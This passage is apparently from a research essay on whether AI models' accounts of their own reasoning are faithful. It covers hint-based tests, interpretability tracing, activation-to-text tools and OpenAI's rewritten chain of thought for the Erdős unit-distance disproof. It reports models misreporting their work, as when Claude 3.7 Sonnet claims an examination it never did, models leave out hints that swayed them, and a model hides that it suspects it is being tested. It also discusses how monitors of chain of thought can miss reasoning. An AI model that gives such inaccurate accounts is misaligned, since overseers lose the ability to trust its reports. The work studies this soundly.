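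One problem asks for every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. It had found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1, but its reasoning contains no such examination.

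The model got the answer right but described work that does not appear in its reasoning. Someone who checked only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the description, though a proof checker would have rejected the argument because of the gap.

The models had not simply memorised these answers, since shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The researchers confirmed 14 of the 17 cases flagged there. The rate of shortcuts was about 17 percentage points lower in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones. The stronger models classified their own steps as illogical when asked in a separate conversation, and Arcuschin and colleagues take this to suggest that the models were aware of the errors. This inference is weak, because a model that recognises an error when asked later did not necessarily recognise it while writing the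 answer.

### Predicting behaviour from explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests built on planted hints and reasoning errors will stop working as models improve, because better models make fewer of the mistakes the tests depend on. This has not yet happened with open-weight models. Young's hints still changed 20 to 45 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

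In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the decision, along with a similar patient who differs in at most two features. It guesses what the first model will decide about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

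**normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

For example, if predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped with prediction, with gains between 11 and 37 percent when averaged over five predictors. The average gain was 43 percent for diagnosing diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

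Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer helped predictors almost as much, producing gains of 28 to 33 percent, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the model's own explanations. The small difference may come from privileged access, but most of the gain does not require it. Similarly, the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's job-applicant study matched the readers' reports without seeing the file.

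In about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

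### Reports of a state

Accounts of discovery often include states as well as reasons, as when the system in the invented case said it got stuck. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports track a model's situation. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7. It could also call a tool described as clearing its internal caches and returning it to a neutral state, but the tool had no effect on the task.

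After a model used the tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops. The soothing description had this effect even when the tool returned a neutral message. Szeider also told the models to report only on the outcome of the task and to ignore soothing language. Gemini and Grok still lowered their ratings, while Claude stopped using the tool.

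Szeider offers two interpretations of this result. The models may have written ratings that suited the description without any relevant change in their processing. Or the description may have changed their processing, as a sugar pill can change a patient's pain, and the ratings may have accurately reflected that change. On either interpretation, the ratings are not a reliable measure of progress on the task. The experiment covers only ratings that the models were required to give, so it cannot show how accurate their reasons for particular answers are.

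### How these results fit together

An explanation can leave out one cause and still be informative about others. Suppose an experimenter plants a doctor's opinion in the prompt, and a model diagnoses heart disease from that opinion and the patient's age and chest pain. An explanation that names only age and chest pain fails the planted-cause test, but it still helps a predictor guess the model's diagnosis for an older patient.

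The results could also be explained if models often gave whatever reason best suited the situation. In ordinary cases that reason would often be correct, because the model's behaviour also follows familiar patterns, and another model could give much the same explanation. It would be wrong where an experimenter had separated the obvious reason from the real one by adding a hint, reversing a question or giving a useless tool a soothing description. Nisbett and Wilson explained people's reports in much the same way. But this cannot explain all the results, since some models acknowledge most of the hints that influence them, even when doing so makes the answer look weaker.

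### From short questions to discoveries

Most of these tests use short questions with a single planted cause that the experimenter knows. A discovery can take thousands of steps and have many causes that nobody has fully identified. Some of the written steps may also matter much more than others. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of open models in which 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. A step can therefore appear in the working record without having contributed to the result.

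Most planted hints are also wrong, whereas a discoverer builds on sources that help. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, the acknowledgement rates for wrong hints overstate how often a system would credit a lemma or paper that helped it.

The chain of thought behind a hard proof, however, could be more complete than these tests suggest. *Reasoning for No Reason* points out that a model can copy a hinted answer without having to reason from the hint. It cannot produce a hard proof that way, and Korbak and colleagues expect models to do more of their reasoning in the written text when a task is hard. This would not make an explanation written afterwards equally reliable. *What Would Falsify It?* treats such explanations as distinct from the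 chain of thought, and most planted-cause tests examine only the chain of thought.

Researchers could test a situation closer to discovery by placing a useful lemma among the files available to a system working on an unsolved problem. They would run the system many times with and without the file and compare how often it found a proof. If the file raised the success rate, they could check how often the system credited it in the successful runs. This would test the system's claims about its sources, but not its explanation of why it tried the lemma when it did.

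## Comparing a model's account with its internal computation

In planted-cause tests, researchers change a model's input and observe its output, so they can establish that a hint altered an answer but not how. Anyone with the model's weights can also examine the computation in between, by recording every number the network computes to produce a token, changing some of those numbers, and seeing whether the output changes. Historians had no comparable way to examine Kepler's or Krebs's thinking. But the numbers are hard to interpret, and most of the work is finding out what they represent.

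### Tracing and intervening

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. A network's basic units, called neurons, are hard to interpret individually because each typically responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the first network's neurons using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it.

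For a particular prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output. They removed the features that contributed little, grouped the rest by meaning, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this two-step route.

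The graph describes the replacement model, so it only suggests how Claude works. To test the graph, the researchers intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". The swap changed the answer, so the Texas features helped produce it and were not just a by-product.

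Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They chose their published examples from the successes. The method also does not explain why the network's attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, move the information they do. A trace backed by an intervention is therefore good evidence that a route exists, but much weaker evidence that it is the only one.

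### How Claude added 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced this answer to two parallel pathways in the model.

The first route is approximate. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The second route is exact but handles only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table, and leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two routes gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

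The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They checked whether the wording of the conversation had made Claude switch to this method, but when they traced how it produced 95, they found the same features as before.

Claude's reply was partly right, since the exact route combines the 6 and the 9. But it left out the approximate route and described a carrying step that does not appear in the graph. The graph is incomplete, so it cannot completely rule out carrying.

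Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until they gave correct answers, which didn't require the method taught in school. A model that did carry the 1 would presumably have given the same reply, so the reply is almost no evidence of which method Claude used.

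The table-like feature was also active outside arithmetic lessons, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where Claude had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This confirms that the feature functions as its label suggests.

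Other models also add by methods not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

In the addition example, Claude had no room to write out its working. The example is therefore a reason to be cautious about a model's explanations of computation it did not write down, but it is weaker evidence about a long chain of thought.

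### An explanation that matched

In another case, a trace supported Claude's explanation. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered visual disturbances, and explained that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't name pre-eclampsia, but features representing it were active inside the network. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

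Claude's stated reason was therefore faithful in the demanding sense, because the activations encoded it and it helped to cause the answer. But this does not show that Claude consulted its activations when it explained itself. It reached the symptom by steps like those in a medical textbook, but it did not compute the sum by a method like the one taught in school. Claude may have given the standard explanation both times and been right about the patient because that explanation happened to be true.

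### Does a model have access to its own process?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models' explanations of their own decisions are "highly plausible" but "questionably faithful". Their main reason, taken from earlier work by Sarkar, is that a model generates an explanation the same way it generates a prediction, with no access to the process behind that prediction, so the explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that models' tendencies to flatter users and invent facts can produce coherent but misleading reasons.

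The last two points are reasons for caution, but they don't show that a model could never report its process correctly. The first point would show this if it were true in general, but its premise doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The same process can produce an answer and then an explanation that uses information left over from producing the answer. Attention layers make this possible. When Claude wrote its reply about carrying, it could still draw on activations from the moment it produced 95. It apparently didn't use them to describe its method, but that doesn't rule out a model that could.

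The argument is stronger when a model explains a proof a day later with access only to the proof, because the activations from the original work are gone.

Whether models have privileged access therefore has to be tested by experiment. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Binder, Song, Plunkett and their colleagues on whether models can describe patterns in their own outputs. Researchers disagree about how to interpret success. A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour might have privileged access, or it might just be good at prediction in general and have learned the patterns the way an outsider could. Comparison with outsiders therefore matters as much here as it did in Nisbett and Bellows's job-applicant study.

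An experimenter can also plant a cause inside the network instead of in the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lindsey that models can sometimes report the content of a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's activations to push it towards a concept. If the concept appears nowhere in the text, someone who reads only the conversation could name it only by luck, so a correct report is evidence that the model has access to its activations. But a model that can name a concept in its activations may still be unable to say how that concept affected an answer. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction in people between the content of thought and the operations that produce it.

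### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to describe its own computation, and whether it learns this better than another model does. They trained small open models, called explainers, on three tasks whose correct answers they could establish separately.

For the first task, the researchers took a feature from inside Llama 3.1 8B and inserted it into the explainer's input as if it were a word. The explainer had to describe the kind of text that activates the feature. For example, the correct description of a feature that responds to Tokyo, NYC and Paris might be "city names". The correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of labelled features, and a language model scored how closely each answer matched them. Its scores agreed with human ratings about 81 percent of the time.

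The second task was to predict the result of an intervention. For example, a model given "Paris is the capital of" answers "France". The researchers replaced some of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, perhaps to "Italy". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and to what, and the researchers could check its prediction against the recorded result.

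In the third task, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether the model would answer differently without the hint, and what it would answer. The researchers then ran the model again without the hint to find out. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the model's answer in about half of them.

| Task | Model explaining itself | Another model explaining it |
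|---|---|---|
| Describing features of Llama 3.1 8B (judge's score out of 100) | 76 | 70 (Qwen3 8B) |
| Predicting the effect of changed activations in Qwen3 8B (exactly right) | 64% | 54% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint from Qwen3 8B's input (exactly right) | 83% | 58% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Before this training, the models' behavior fit Herrewijnen and colleagues' doubts well. Qwen3 8B predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half. After training, its predictions were much better than those of an equally trained outsider, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no access to its internal computation.

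A closely related model can share the advantage on the first task. Llama 3 8B scored 77 at describing the features of Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B's own score of 76. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a layer to convert the smaller model's activations into a form resembling the larger model's. Much of the advantage on this task therefore seems to come from sharing an internal format.

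Li, Guo and colleagues also used a separate model to test how well each description predicted the feature's activity, and the explainer's descriptions did slightly better than the official labels. A score of 76 therefore partly measures agreement with labels that contain errors.

The hint task most closely resembles an overseer asking what influenced an answer. Qwen scored 87 out of 100 at judging whether the hint would change its own answer, and Llama scored 70.5 at judging the same thing about Qwen. The score weights both outcomes equally. If each model were equally accurate on both outcomes, Qwen's statement that the hint mattered would have a likelihood ratio of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and Llama's would have a ratio of about 2.4. An overseer who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the hint mattered would raise that estimate to about 63 percent based on Qwen's statement, but only to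 about 37 percent based on Llama's.

Qwen may have done this without observing its own mechanisms. The trained explainer began as a copy of the model it was explaining, so it could have estimated its own answers with and without the hint. An outsider cannot make these estimates as well, so the ability counts as privileged access. But it is knowledge of hypothetical behavior, and an account of a discovery usually describes what the system actually did.

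Training of this kind would also be hard to extend to discoveries. The researchers needed tens of thousands of examples with known answers, which were easy to produce because each required only a short run. To find out whether a system would have proved a theorem without a certain lemma, someone would have to repeat the whole search, probably many times. Li, Guo and colleagues advise checking these self-descriptions with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

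### A change of priorities

A complete map of a model's computation would settle many disputes about its explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards one, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

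Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread early evidence as showing that neurons combine unrelated concepts arbitrarily, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If he is right, researchers could trace the original network without a replacement model, which would remove one source of error from results like the addition example. They would still have to work out how the neurons act together.

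One reason for the new priorities is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The more a model's written reasoning leaves out, the more overseers may need evidence from inside the network. Lindsey considers translating internal activity into text tractable, but the resulting tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

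### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such a tool, a natural language autoencoder, from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives the activation at one point in the network and writes a short description of it. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains why the second copy is necessary: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark the description right or wrong directly. Training instead rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The score is

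**share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / variation among activations)**

where zero is no better than guessing the average activation every time and one is perfect. Both copies first practised on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

These descriptions are accounts too, and a good score does not make every claim in them true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reward does not require the text to relate to the activation's meaning. They found that descriptions usually got the theme right but often invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who does not appear in it. The king's name could still help the second copy reconstruct the activation, because it points to the right dynasty. Because users of these tools judge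 descriptions mainly by the score, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines what it indicates about each separate claim.

More training does not necessarily solve this problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) finds that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also include more details that the context does not support. Chen instead trains the first copy on the whole range of activations that could fit a description, rather than on a single reconstruction. In three families of models, this kept the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

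In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on tasks similar to an overseer's, such as detecting that a model had been misled by a hint or had silently fabricated something. Performance on every task improved early in training, but longer training made it worse on some. The researchers improved the results by using activations from several layers and positions and by reducing the number of false claims.

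### Checking a translation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so users can compare these descriptions. But neighbouring activations have much in common, and the same copy of the model describes them all, so matching descriptions are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

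Another tool, the J++ lens, would provide better corroboration. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe it in *Circuits Updates* (2026) as outputting separate words for the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Separate words leave less room for a made-up story than a written description does, although the lens can also produce spurious words, which its designers filter out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

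The best checks use evidence that no copy of the model wrote. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. The faulty data existed whether or not the descriptions were accurate, so finding it corroborated them.

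Researchers can also test a description of a model's activations by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This steered Claude to end the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

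A similar test could help check the explanation from the system that said it turned to a lemma because its induction got stuck. Someone with the system's weights and full chain of thought could run the text through the network again and read descriptions of its internal state from before the induction failed. If those descriptions already mentioned the lemma, the stated cause would be doubtful. Suppressing the lemma in the network at that point and letting the system continue would test whether the early plan affected what it did next.

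States such as suspicion or being stuck are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to detect when Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They had no record of Claude's actual beliefs to compare the descriptions with, so they checked how often the descriptions mentioned this suspicion. As they expected, it came up more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. These results support using the method to compare large groups of transcripts, but an overseer who wants to know whether a system really got stuck usually has only one transcript.

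## The records published with AI discoveries in 2026

An investigator needs a model's weights to look inside it, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude, and the full text of its reasoning to replay it. Outsiders have neither for OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known AI discoveries of 2026. They have to work from documents, as Kepler's historians did. Kepler's letters survive in his own words, but OpenAI published only a rewritten version of the model's reasoning.

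### Points one unit apart

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed in a plane. OpenAI explains that points along a line give n − 1 such pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better in 1946 by using numbers that are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point in a square grid can have 16 others exactly √65 away, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Each further suitable prime factor doubles the number of these neighbours but also lengthens the distance, which requires a larger grid. The total number of pairs therefore reaches only about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and the extra exponent, C/log log n, approaches zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and eventually offered $500 for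 a proof or a disproof.

The model proved that for infinitely many n there are at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. It replaced the grid with number fields, larger number systems in which each element has f complex coordinates instead of one. Erdős had kept one number system and used more and more primes. The model kept a fixed set of t primes and let f grow, so that each prime broke into more and more factors. These factors supply directions whose number grows exponentially with f, and each direction has length 1 in every coordinate. The model then took a bounded block of points and kept only the first coordinate of each, which gives n distinct points in the plane. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that n is at most e^(Bf) for some constant B, which leads to

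**unit-distance pairs ≥ ½ n · e^(γf/2) ≥ ½ n^(1 + γ/2B)**

where γ = t log 2 − log H. Each fixed prime adds log 2 to γ. The term log H is a loss, because a combination of prime factors in these fields does not always belong to an actual number. The proof works if the gain exceeds the loss.

Nine outside mathematicians simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) gives their version, in which the improvement is tiny, with a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, has since raised δ to 0.014.

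Readers can check the theorem without trusting the model. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof assumes only two results from earlier work, and a separate Lean version of roughly 33,000 lines assumes the same two. Neither version contains information about how the model found the argument.

### From the model's reasoning to the published proof

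OpenAI published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a 125-page document whose abstract calls it a "rewritten summary", but has not published the raw chain of thought. The company does not explain in the document or its announcement who or what did the rewriting, how long the original was, or what the rewriter left out. OpenAI's paper also includes the prompt and the model's final answer verbatim. The rest is an exposition that people edited, adding references and reorganising the proofs.

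| Record | Who wrote the words | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought (unpublished) | The model, during the work | The reasoning it wrote down |
| Rewritten summary, 125 pages | Unknown | Attempts, doubts, failures and the final route |
| Final answer, about three pages | The model, at the end | The finished proof |
| OpenAI's paper | People at OpenAI, with AI assistance | The proof explained, with references |
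| The mathematicians' paper | Nine outside mathematicians | A simpler proof and personal comments |

The final answer leaves out the model's failed attempts, the same fault Medawar found in scientific papers. The summary includes many of them, but unlike the final answer, it may not be in the model's own words.

One of the wrong turns concerns the order in which the model chose the field and the primes. In the final answer, it builds a field first and then picks primes that split in it, meaning that they break into as many factors as possible. In the summary, the model also tries fixing t primes first and then looking for a field in which they all split. This construction fails because the gain grows like t, while the loss grows roughly like t^(3/2) log t. When the field is chosen first, using ℓ primes to build it, the gain grows like ℓ² and the loss only like ℓ log ℓ. The summary attributes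 the earlier failure to "choosing the primes in the wrong order", but the final answer does not mention the attempt.

The summary also repeats itself. Attempts to limit the number of pairs by treating the points as a rigid framework, or by counting closed loops of four segments, fail in the first few pages and again thirty pages later. Someone inventing a good story would probably have cut these passages, so the repetition is modest evidence that the summary stays fairly close to the original, though it doesn't help in judging what the summary leaves out.

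Hindsight may have influenced other passages. The class group sorts combinations of prime factors into classes, and only one class contains the combinations that belong to actual numbers. If there are far more combinations than classes, many must share a class, but not necessarily that one. At one point in the summary, the model counts as though they do share that one, and the text describes this count as "still provisional". Within a dozen pages, the model reaches the fix used in the final answer, which is to divide one combination by another from the same class, because this always gives an actual number. The model may have written "still provisional" because it noticed the gap immediately, or a rewriter who knew that a correction was coming may have added the phrase to avoid printing a plain mistake.

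The failures described above are all mathematical, and like Kepler's, they make the eventual success look more impressive. A rewriter working for the company would have had reason to remove a different kind of passage, such as one in which the model looked for a way to satisfy the grader without solving the problem. There is no evidence that the raw text contained such a passage. But one would expect the summary to leave it out whether or not it existed, so an overseer could not use the summary to rule it out.

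### What the mathematicians inferred

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before the announcement, and each of the nine added comments to the joint paper. Several drew conclusions from what they call the model's chain of thought. Their introduction quotes the words "Number fields deserve a closer look" from it, and Arul Shankar, a number theorist, locates the crucial idea in the paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that". Both phrases appear word for word in the rewritten summary. The mathematicians may have read only the summary, or they may have seen a raw text and the rewriting left these phrases unchanged. They do not say which, and they never describe the text they quote as rewritten.

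The editing matters most for Shankar's main inference. He notes that a significant majority of the thoughts aim at a counterexample, although most mathematicians believed the conjecture. From this he infers some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. But the majority could be partly a product of the editing if the rewriter shortened failed proofs more than failed counterexamples. Even a complete transcript could not establish a predisposition on its own, because a predisposition is a tendency across many attempts.

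OpenAI's announcement quotes Shankar's conclusion that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The proof gives him grounds for that opinion. But to the extent that he relied on the summary, which OpenAI supplied, his opinion is not independent evidence that the summary is accurate.

The prompt is a better check on one part of the story. In it, OpenAI asked the model to prove either that the conjectured bound holds or that it fails, and described both outcomes in similar terms. If the company printed the whole prompt, nobody told the model to look for a counterexample. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, considers that instruction the first hint a human expert would have needed. He had thought a little about the problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the bound.

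Gowers tries to estimate how hard the proof was to find by imagining an expert who is given a series of hints and asking how short the series could be. His second hint is to generalise the best known construction, and Sawin suggested a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the whole series is fairly short, and shorter than the one an expert would have needed for another famous result in the same area. He does not claim that the model followed these steps, and his estimate of the proof's difficulty does not establish that it did. He adds that he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he does not say that this happened.

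He also warns that a lot of additional "actual thought" might lie behind each step of what the model presents as its chain of thought. For example, the model might have compared many alternatives internally before writing the sentence about number fields, or almost none. Even the raw text would not show which, since Korbak and colleagues accept that shorter computations need not appear in writing.

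Some evidence suggests that the summary follows the real path at the decisive point. Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues why people had missed the construction. If the field stays fixed while the set of points grows, every field gives essentially the bound Erdős already had, so nothing suggests that a larger field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but found this "very scary". In the summary, the same obstacle appears a page before the crucial idea. A larger field gives more choices for each prime but also a greater loss, and the two effects cancel. The next step is to suppose that a fixed prime splits completely in a field of high degree, and it comes with the remark that "the construction is frightening".

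A rewriter would have needed to understand the problem well to add this obstacle, and would have had little reason to add it unless something similar appeared in the original. Sawin's explanation is not independent of the model, because he wrote it after studying the proof and may have read the summary too. But anyone can check his calculation, which confirms that the obstacle was real.

Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, lists what a mathematician would have needed to succeed, including a belief that other number fields were worth exploring. He says the AI met every condition. The summary supports the weaker claim that the model kept number fields under consideration, which does not require much belief in them. When number fields first come up, the model writes that "the bookkeeping may kill the gain", and it returns to other approaches for many pages.

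### Why the model used 3

An explanation can gradually be lost as it passes from one document to the next, as the model's choice of the number 3 shows. The fields in the proof form a tower, an infinite sequence in which each field contains the one before. The degree of each step is a power of some prime, and the model used 3. In its final answer, the model explains in parentheses that this "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues", where "dyadic" means relating to the prime 2.

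The reason for using 3 rather than 2 is mathematically sound. The proof needs a tower of totally real fields, which are fields that lie entirely on the real line however they are embedded in the complex numbers. A step of degree 2 can break this, for example by adding the square root of a negative number, so a proof that uses 2 has to exclude such steps. This cannot happen with 3, because a step that left the real line would have complex conjugation among its symmetries. Conjugation has order 2, meaning that it changes some numbers but doing it twice changes nothing, and a group with an odd number of symmetries has no element of order 2.

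Alon and colleagues nevertheless write that the reason for using the prime 3 is unclear. They mention one line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" that disappear with 3, and rebuild the proof with 2, which they find slightly simpler to write down. OpenAI's summary, though, covers the choice over several pages. In it, the model works through the argument with 2, lists the remaining complications, then repeats the argument with 3. According to the last sentence of the summary, using 3 removes those complications.

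The mathematicians received the proof intact but missed the reason for one of its choices, which appears in a parenthesis near the top of the final answer. A footnote in their paper may explain why. The AI proof, as they call it, is a file that the model generated "in one shot" and that people then refined with Codex, an OpenAI tool. If the parenthesis was lost in that refinement, the mathematicians never saw it in the proof. Their reference to a single line could mean that they did not read all 125 pages closely, or that they had a different version.

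The stated reason could be true even though the experts managed without 3, since people often choose a method to avoid a difficulty that turns out to be small. But a model that picked 3 because similar proofs in its training data used odd primes could have written the same parenthesis. The summary makes the stated reason more likely, because the complaints about 2 come before the switch. This assumes the rewriter kept the order, and even then the complaints might not have caused the switch. Someone with access to the model could test this by removing the complaints and rerunning it from the point of the switch.

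### Sources the model did not name

Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the chain of thought "likely indicates" that the model used work by the number theorists Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. The summary refers to "Hajir–Maire-type constructions" for building towers in which chosen primes split. The final answer does not name them, but cites the older theorems of Golod and Shafarevich and describes the argument as standard. In Young's tests, models likewise mentioned a hint far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers.

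The mathematics gives some evidence about which of their papers the model drew on. In 2021 Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna published a method for building towers in which infinitely many primes split. The model used a weaker version of the argument that handles only finitely many, and Alon and colleagues call its reasoning "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect because the stronger result was available. A model closely following the 2021 paper would probably have used that result, so the proof fits better with knowledge of earlier work, or of the general method, than with direct use of that paper.

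Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, points out that a missing citation means less when an AI system has written the proof. The profession requires mathematicians to cite whatever influenced them, so if a human paper failed to cite closely related work, they would assume that its author did not know the work. They could not assume this about the model, which is in some sense "familiar" with all of the earlier literature, so a missing citation is hardly evidence that the model made the discovery independently.

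OpenAI's edited paper partly corrects the omission by describing the construction as a special case of the Hajir–Maire method and citing the relevant work. This is fair to Hajir and Maire, but a historian who had only the edited paper might conclude that the model had acknowledged them.

Wood also notes that the result does not show all the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős problems and announced the most important one it solved. The published reasoning was therefore selected from a successful run, much as Millikan's 58 drops were selected from a larger set. If the model often starts with optimistic suppositions and usually fails, the supposition this proof depended on looks less like insight and more like one of many guesses. OpenAI says it later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation.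 Those rates would help to settle whether the supposition was insight or a guess, but only for this problem.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, made a broader complaint. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes him as saying that OpenAI disclosed nothing about its methods, human-written prompts, training data or use of computing resources. The article adds that the company did not release the model's original output. Both statements are slightly overstated, since the paper includes the final answer and a prompt that the company says an AI wrote. But it does not include the instructions that produced the prompt, identify the model or describe the training data. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can find out how much relevant material the model was trained on.

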